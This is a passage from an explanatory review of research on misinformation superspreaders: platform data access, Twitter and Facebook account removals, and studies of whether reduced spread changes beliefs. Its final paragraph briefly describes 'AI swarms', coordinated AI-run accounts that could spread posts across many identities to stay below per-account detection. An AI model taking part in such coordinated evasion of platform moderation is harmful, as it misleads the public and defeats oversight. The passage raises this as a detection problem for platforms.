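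Meta offered researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called it "a very good-faith effort", according to Alabama Public Radio (2024), but only researchers at qualified academic or nonprofit institutions could apply to use it. Brandi Geurkink, who leads a coalition of independent technology researchers, said in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* that colleagues had told her some searches that once returned hundreds of results now returned fewer than 50. These reports are anecdotal, but missing posts would be a serious problem for a ranking like Top FIBers. An account with 60 widely shared posts can't have an h-index above 20 if the search finds only 20 of them, and the order of the accounts would change if the search missed more posts from some than from others.

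### Could anyone run the tracker again?

A team with enough money could probably run such a tracker on X. Renault and colleagues used a paid service to collect their random sample of 474,394 tweets, so researchers could still get data in bulk after free access ended. A tracker would have to search for links to hundreds of websites every month. In 2020 the Decahose, a 10% sample of tweets, contained about 240,000 relevant tweets a month, so the full number was around 2.4 million. Calculating the h-index takes much less data, only the original posts and their reshare counts. But a public tracker that relied on a paid service would depend on prices and rules that X can change.

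The EU's Digital Services Act offers another route by requiring the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data. CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, says in *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle* that CrowdTangle inspired this part of the law and that some people call it "the CrowdTangle provision". Meta closed the tool soon after the provision took effect.

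The European Commission has since begun to enforce the rule. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access. Enforcement could improve access, but it doesn't guarantee the kind of search that Top FIBers needed. The law covers research into risks within the EU, so a team in Indiana would have to show that its project qualified. Even then, it would need separate permission to publish the names of accounts every month.

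A new tracker would be easiest to build on a network with open data, such as Bluesky. In its annual report, the Observatory said it was already preparing to collect data from Bluesky, Mastodon and TikTok. A Bluesky ranking would help test the method, but it wouldn't show who spreads low-credibility content to the much larger audiences on Facebook and X. For Facebook, there is still no clear evidence that an outside team could produce a reliable public ranking like the one that ended in 2024.

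## Should platforms act against superspreaders first?

The main argument for starting with superspreaders is efficiency. A platform can't check millions of posts by hand, but a small team could review ten accounts, or even a thousand. Finding those accounts takes little more than reshare counts and a list of websites. If a third of the retweets start with ten accounts, few other uses of moderators' time could achieve as much. DeVerna and colleagues also present evidence that Twitter was neglecting the superspreaders who mattered most.

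### Did Twitter go easy on prominent accounts?

When the researchers checked their 250 superspreaders, Twitter had suspended 111. It had verified 48, meaning it had confirmed who ran them. Only 3% of the suspended accounts, or about three, were verified, so Twitter had suspended roughly 6% of the verified superspreaders and 53% of the unverified ones. It had also suspended accounts with more than 150,000 followers less often than smaller ones. The pattern was similar at other follower thresholds.

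The gap between verified and unverified accounts is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that Twitter was lenient with verified accounts. The comparison doesn't account for what the accounts posted or which rules they broke. Twitter suspended accounts for breaking its rules, and linking to a low-credibility source didn't necessarily break any. Anonymous accounts may also have been more likely to post spam, threaten people or evade earlier bans. A fair test would compare verified and unverified accounts that had broken the same rules equally often, and only Twitter had the records needed to do that.

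DeVerna and colleagues point to internal Facebook documents about a programme that exempted high-profile users from some or all of its rules. The documents make special treatment at Twitter more believable, but they concern another company. The researchers also suggest that platforms may hesitate to suspend prominent accounts for fear of bad publicity and political pressure. Scimex's press summary, *Twitter may have been overlooking misinformation superspreaders*, presented this possibility as a finding about Twitter's motives.

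Moderation achieves less when platforms spare prominent accounts. According to *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, verified accounts made up less than 6% of those that posted low-credibility vaccine content but received about 34% of the retweets. If Twitter had acted only against unverified accounts, it would not have affected those retweets.

### What a suspension takes away

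A suspension also removes everything else an account would have posted. The median account on the h-index list shared low-credibility sources in 7% of its links, so suspending it would remove about 13 other links for every low-credibility one. On the Influence list, the median was 3%, or about 32 other links for every low-credibility one. These figures exclude accounts that Twitter had already suspended, which may have linked to such sources more often. DeVerna and colleagues add that some accounts may deliberately post harmless material to mask the rest.

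They warn that suspensions may conflict with freedom of speech, and they want researchers and companies to evaluate other approaches. Platforms have several options:

- Suspension, or deplatforming, shuts down the whole account.
- Demotion leaves posts up but shows them to fewer people. A platform can demote everything an account posts or only certain links.
- A strike system increases the penalty each time an account breaks a rule. In March 2021 Twitter introduced one with five strikes for medical misinformation, which started with warnings and ended in removal.
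- A label adds a warning or some context to a post and leaves it in place.

Demoting only the links to low-credibility sources would avoid most of the harm to other speech. But a platform could demote these links for everyone without ranking accounts, which would also reach the thousands of smaller accounts that start the rest of the spread. DeVerna and colleagues suggest redesigning platforms to reward people for sharing trustworthy content.

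A ranking of accounts is more useful when someone also has to judge individual posts. The h-index doesn't measure whether the linked articles are accurate, and a strike system doesn't account for how far posts spread. A platform could combine the two by using the h-index to decide whose posts moderators review first and penalising only the posts that break a rule. Users would no longer be penalised for sharing accurate articles from listed sites. Conservatives would probably still be penalised more often, since they share more low-credibility material even by the ratings of balanced panels.

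Timing matters as well as reach. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, which simulated account bans using data on real incidents, takes it into account. A large account that regularly shares stories within their first five minutes does more to spread them than a small one that joins hours later. The researchers also say small accounts might keep a story going after a platform removes the large ones.

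### Twitter's mass removal in January 2021

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's, in the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. McCabe, Lazer and colleagues studied the effects in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), using a panel of Twitter users they had matched to US voter records.

Twitter removed 1,361 of the 599,686 people in the panel, or about 0.2%, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Those people had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, so removing them would by itself have cut the total by about a quarter. About 26% of the remaining members had followed at least one removed account, and they retweeted less misinformation afterwards, partly because they could no longer retweet the removed accounts.

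Other heavy sharers left by choice. The university release *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024) reports that the number of "super sharers", the top 0.1% of misinformation sharers in the panel, fell by more than half from about 600. The number of people sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

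It is harder to say how much of this the removals caused. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that misinformation sharing fell straight after the 2016 election but stayed fairly high after the 2020 election until 6 January, so the drop in January 2021 wasn't just the usual lull after a vote. But the removals coincided with the attack and heavy news coverage of it, and McCabe and colleagues say they couldn't reliably estimate the size of the removals' effect. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that banned users often move to platforms such as Telegram or Gab, where an increase might cancel out the reduction on Twitter.

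The study is encouraging for the idea that platforms should act against accounts rather than posts, but it doesn't test removing only a short list of superspreaders. Twitter removed tens of thousands of accounts at once, and the researchers counted what panel members shared, not which accounts had written the original tweets.

A later study followed Twitter for much longer and reached a gloomier conclusion. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected over 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. They grouped the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. For each community, they fitted a statistical model to the period before Twitter's new policies and compared its projections with what happened afterward.

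Twitter's targets did lose share of tweets, but neighbouring communities grew. After the January removals, the odds that a tweet came from the community around Trump were 86% lower than the model had predicted. The share from a community of prominent US vaccine sceptics, which included half of the "Disinformation Dozen", also fell below the forecast. During the five-strikes period, however, the odds that a tweet came from right-wing influencers were 3.6 times the forecast, and the odds for right-wing commentators were 2.7 times the forecast. Vaccine-sceptical communities as a whole went from about 25% of the tweets in the sample to about 60%.

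These are shares, so they can rise without anyone tweeting more. If the sceptics had tweeted at a constant rate and everyone else had tweeted 78% less about vaccines, the sceptics' share would still have gone from 25% to 60%. Many people may well have lost interest once they had been vaccinated. But a loss of interest can't easily explain why tweets from sceptical communities went from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

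Broniatowski and colleagues avoid saying that Twitter's policies caused the increases. They think an outside event is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to affect mainly the sceptics, strongly and for many months. Vaccine mandates might fit that description, since they angered sceptics far more than supporters and stayed in the news for much of the period.

The two Twitter studies could both be right. McCabe and colleagues measured misinformation on all subjects over a few weeks, while Broniatowski and colleagues measured vaccine tweets over nearly two years. Removing accounts could have reduced misinformation at first and then let other accounts attract the same audience. The dismantling analysis doesn't account for this kind of substitution.

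### Facebook's vaccine policy

Facebook's experience also suggests that audiences find replacements. In November 2020 it removed Stop Mandatory Vaccination, one of its largest antivaccine pages, and in December it said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 antivaccine pages and 92 antivaccine groups with pages and groups that supported vaccination, from a year before the November removal until February 2022.

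Facebook removed 37 of the antivaccine pages and 28 of the groups, nearly a third of each. Posts on the pages fell to 49% of the number predicted from earlier trends, and posts in the groups fell to 32%. But engagement, which counts likes, comments, shares and other reactions, didn't clearly fall. In the groups it was 33% above the forecast, though that increase wasn't significant compared with the pro-vaccine groups.

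Engagement with the pages was 27% below the forecast, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% below to 90% above, so the policy could have greatly reduced engagement or not reduced it at all. The policy's effect is also hard to isolate because vaccines became available just as it began. Comparing antivaccine pages with pro-vaccine ones accounts for this only if the arrival of vaccines affected interest in both equally.

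The researchers think demand moved to the pages and groups that survived. A simulation matched the later data best when they assumed this. Links to the less moderated platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab also became about three times as common. If the researchers are right, removing the biggest accounts will do less than a count of their past retweets suggests, at least on a subject many people are keen to read about. However, Facebook removed posts and accounts at about the same time, so the study can't show the effect of removing accounts alone.

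### Does less spread mean less harm?

A platform could reduce the spread of low-credibility content and still change very few people's beliefs. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that most people see little false or extreme content, and that those who see a lot have usually sought it out. They also warn against using shares to measure what people see. In one study they cite, fake news sites received 7% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

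This is a serious problem for the superspreader study, because an account could draw thousands of retweets from people who already agree with it. Budak and colleagues still want to hold platforms accountable for exposure among the small groups who see the most false and extreme content, because the risk of real harm is greatest there. Acting against superspreaders would fit that advice if those groups are their main audience, but the retweet data can't show whether they are.

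The experiment closest to a policy against repeat offenders took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. For three months, the platforms removed those sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, says in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that exposure to the sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims and political polarisation, changed.

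The experiment assigned feed changes at random, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than any before-and-after comparison. But the change was small. The average Facebook user lost about three posts out of 250 a day, and Meta was already running emergency measures against misinformation for everyone. Estimates were also less precise for the heaviest consumers of untrustworthy sources, who matter most here. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. The experiment also didn't change what the volunteers' friends saw, whereas removing a superspreader for everyone might affect what people hear from friends, politicians and journalists.

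In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether time on social media affects how well people tell true claims from false ones. They surveyed two panels of Americans several times, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic, and tracked volunteers' online activity. Participants judged whether claims from recent popular stories were true. They averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and tracked time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram made no significant difference.

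That is good evidence against the idea that social media generally makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood, but much weaker evidence about superspreaders. The researchers measured time on each platform, not whether anyone had seen particular claims, so someone who watches cooking videos for two hours a day counts as a heavier user than someone who reads antivaccine posts for ten minutes.

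In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) estimated that antivaccine tweets led about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021, with a 95% credible interval of 572,000 to 926,000. They attributed at least 29,000 cases and 430 deaths to those refusals.

They started with 26 million tweets that they could place in a US county, and a text classifier labelled 2.2 million of them antivaccine. They then estimated each county's exposure per person:

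$$E_c = \frac{1}{P_c}\sum_d s_{cd}\,A_d$$

Here $P_c$ is the population of county *c*, $A_d$ is the number of antivaccine tweets from county *d* in a given period, and $s_{cd}$ is the share of *c*'s retweets about COVID-19 that were of tweets from *d*. Suppose a county of 100,000 people takes three-quarters of its retweets from a county that produced 400 antivaccine tweets, and the rest from one that produced 80. The weighted average is 320 tweets, so the first county's exposure is 0.0032 per person.

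The researchers put this number into a model of the epidemic in which people who are willing to be vaccinated become unwilling at the rate

$$\gamma = \gamma_e E + \gamma_p$$

The first term is the effect of antivaccine tweets, and $\gamma_p$ covers everything else. Fitting the model to vaccination and case records gave a $\gamma_e$ of about 0.21, clearly above zero.

The model's weak point is $\gamma_p$, the rate at which causes other than Twitter increased hesitancy. Each county has its own starting level of hesitancy, but $\gamma_p$ is the same in every county. People in conservative counties probably retweeted people in other conservative counties, and they may also have heard more criticism of vaccines on television and from local politicians. The model could attribute some of the effect of that criticism to Twitter.

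Bollenbacher and colleagues did test some alternative explanations. The effect disappeared when they shuffled exposure among counties, and the retweet network didn't match the pattern of Facebook friendships between places. They also got similar results when they allowed existing hesitancy in a county to produce more hesitancy there. These checks make the result more credible, but they don't rule out partisan media or politicians as a shared cause.

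The estimate conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. It amounts to roughly one American in 440, and less than 3% of the 27 million people who, according to the model, became hesitant during those months. An effect of that size would have changed the minds of two or three of the 1,010 people whose social media use Li and colleagues tracked during the pandemic. A study like theirs would almost certainly miss it, even though it would matter a great deal nationally.

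The 750,000 also covers all antivaccine tweets, not just those that started with superspreaders or linked to low-credibility sources. Other misleading content may do more damage. Rizoiu's article for UTS cites an estimate that misleading COVID-19 vaccine content that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the content they flagged. If that is even roughly right, a ranking based only on links to low-credibility sources would miss many of the most harmful posts.

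### What Meta and X do now

Both companies have cut back on penalising accounts for misinformation. Twitter stopped enforcing its medical misinformation policy, including the five strikes, on 23 November 2022, soon after Musk's takeover. It also restored Trump's account that month. DeVerna and colleagues note that X laid off much of its moderation staff and disbanded its election integrity team.

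In April 2025, Meta ended its US third-party fact-checking programme, which had supplied the record it needed to identify repeat offenders. In the 2020 experiment, for instance, a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice. UTS quotes Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues as saying that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States. Meta has replaced the programme with Community Notes, which X also uses. Notes reduce resharing once they appear, but they usually appear after a post has spread widely. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged them an inadequate substitute.

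A note that arrives two days late does little to stop a post, but it could still help to identify repeat offenders. Either company could calculate an account's h-index from its posts with notes that users had rated helpful, which would replace the list of websites with judgments about individual posts. This method would miss any misleading post on which users never agreed.

Someone who controls many accounts can also easily evade any ranking of single accounts. If one account writes 100 low-credibility posts and each gets 100 retweets, its h-index is 100, but if 100 accounts write one of those posts each, every account has an h-index of 1. State-backed influence operations already rotate accounts to stay below detection thresholds, according to UTS. Menczer co-wrote a 2026 article in Science on AI swarms, which are large groups of AI-run accounts that work together. A swarm could divide up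 its posts in the same way. To catch it, a platform would have to look for coordination between accounts, even low-ranked ones.
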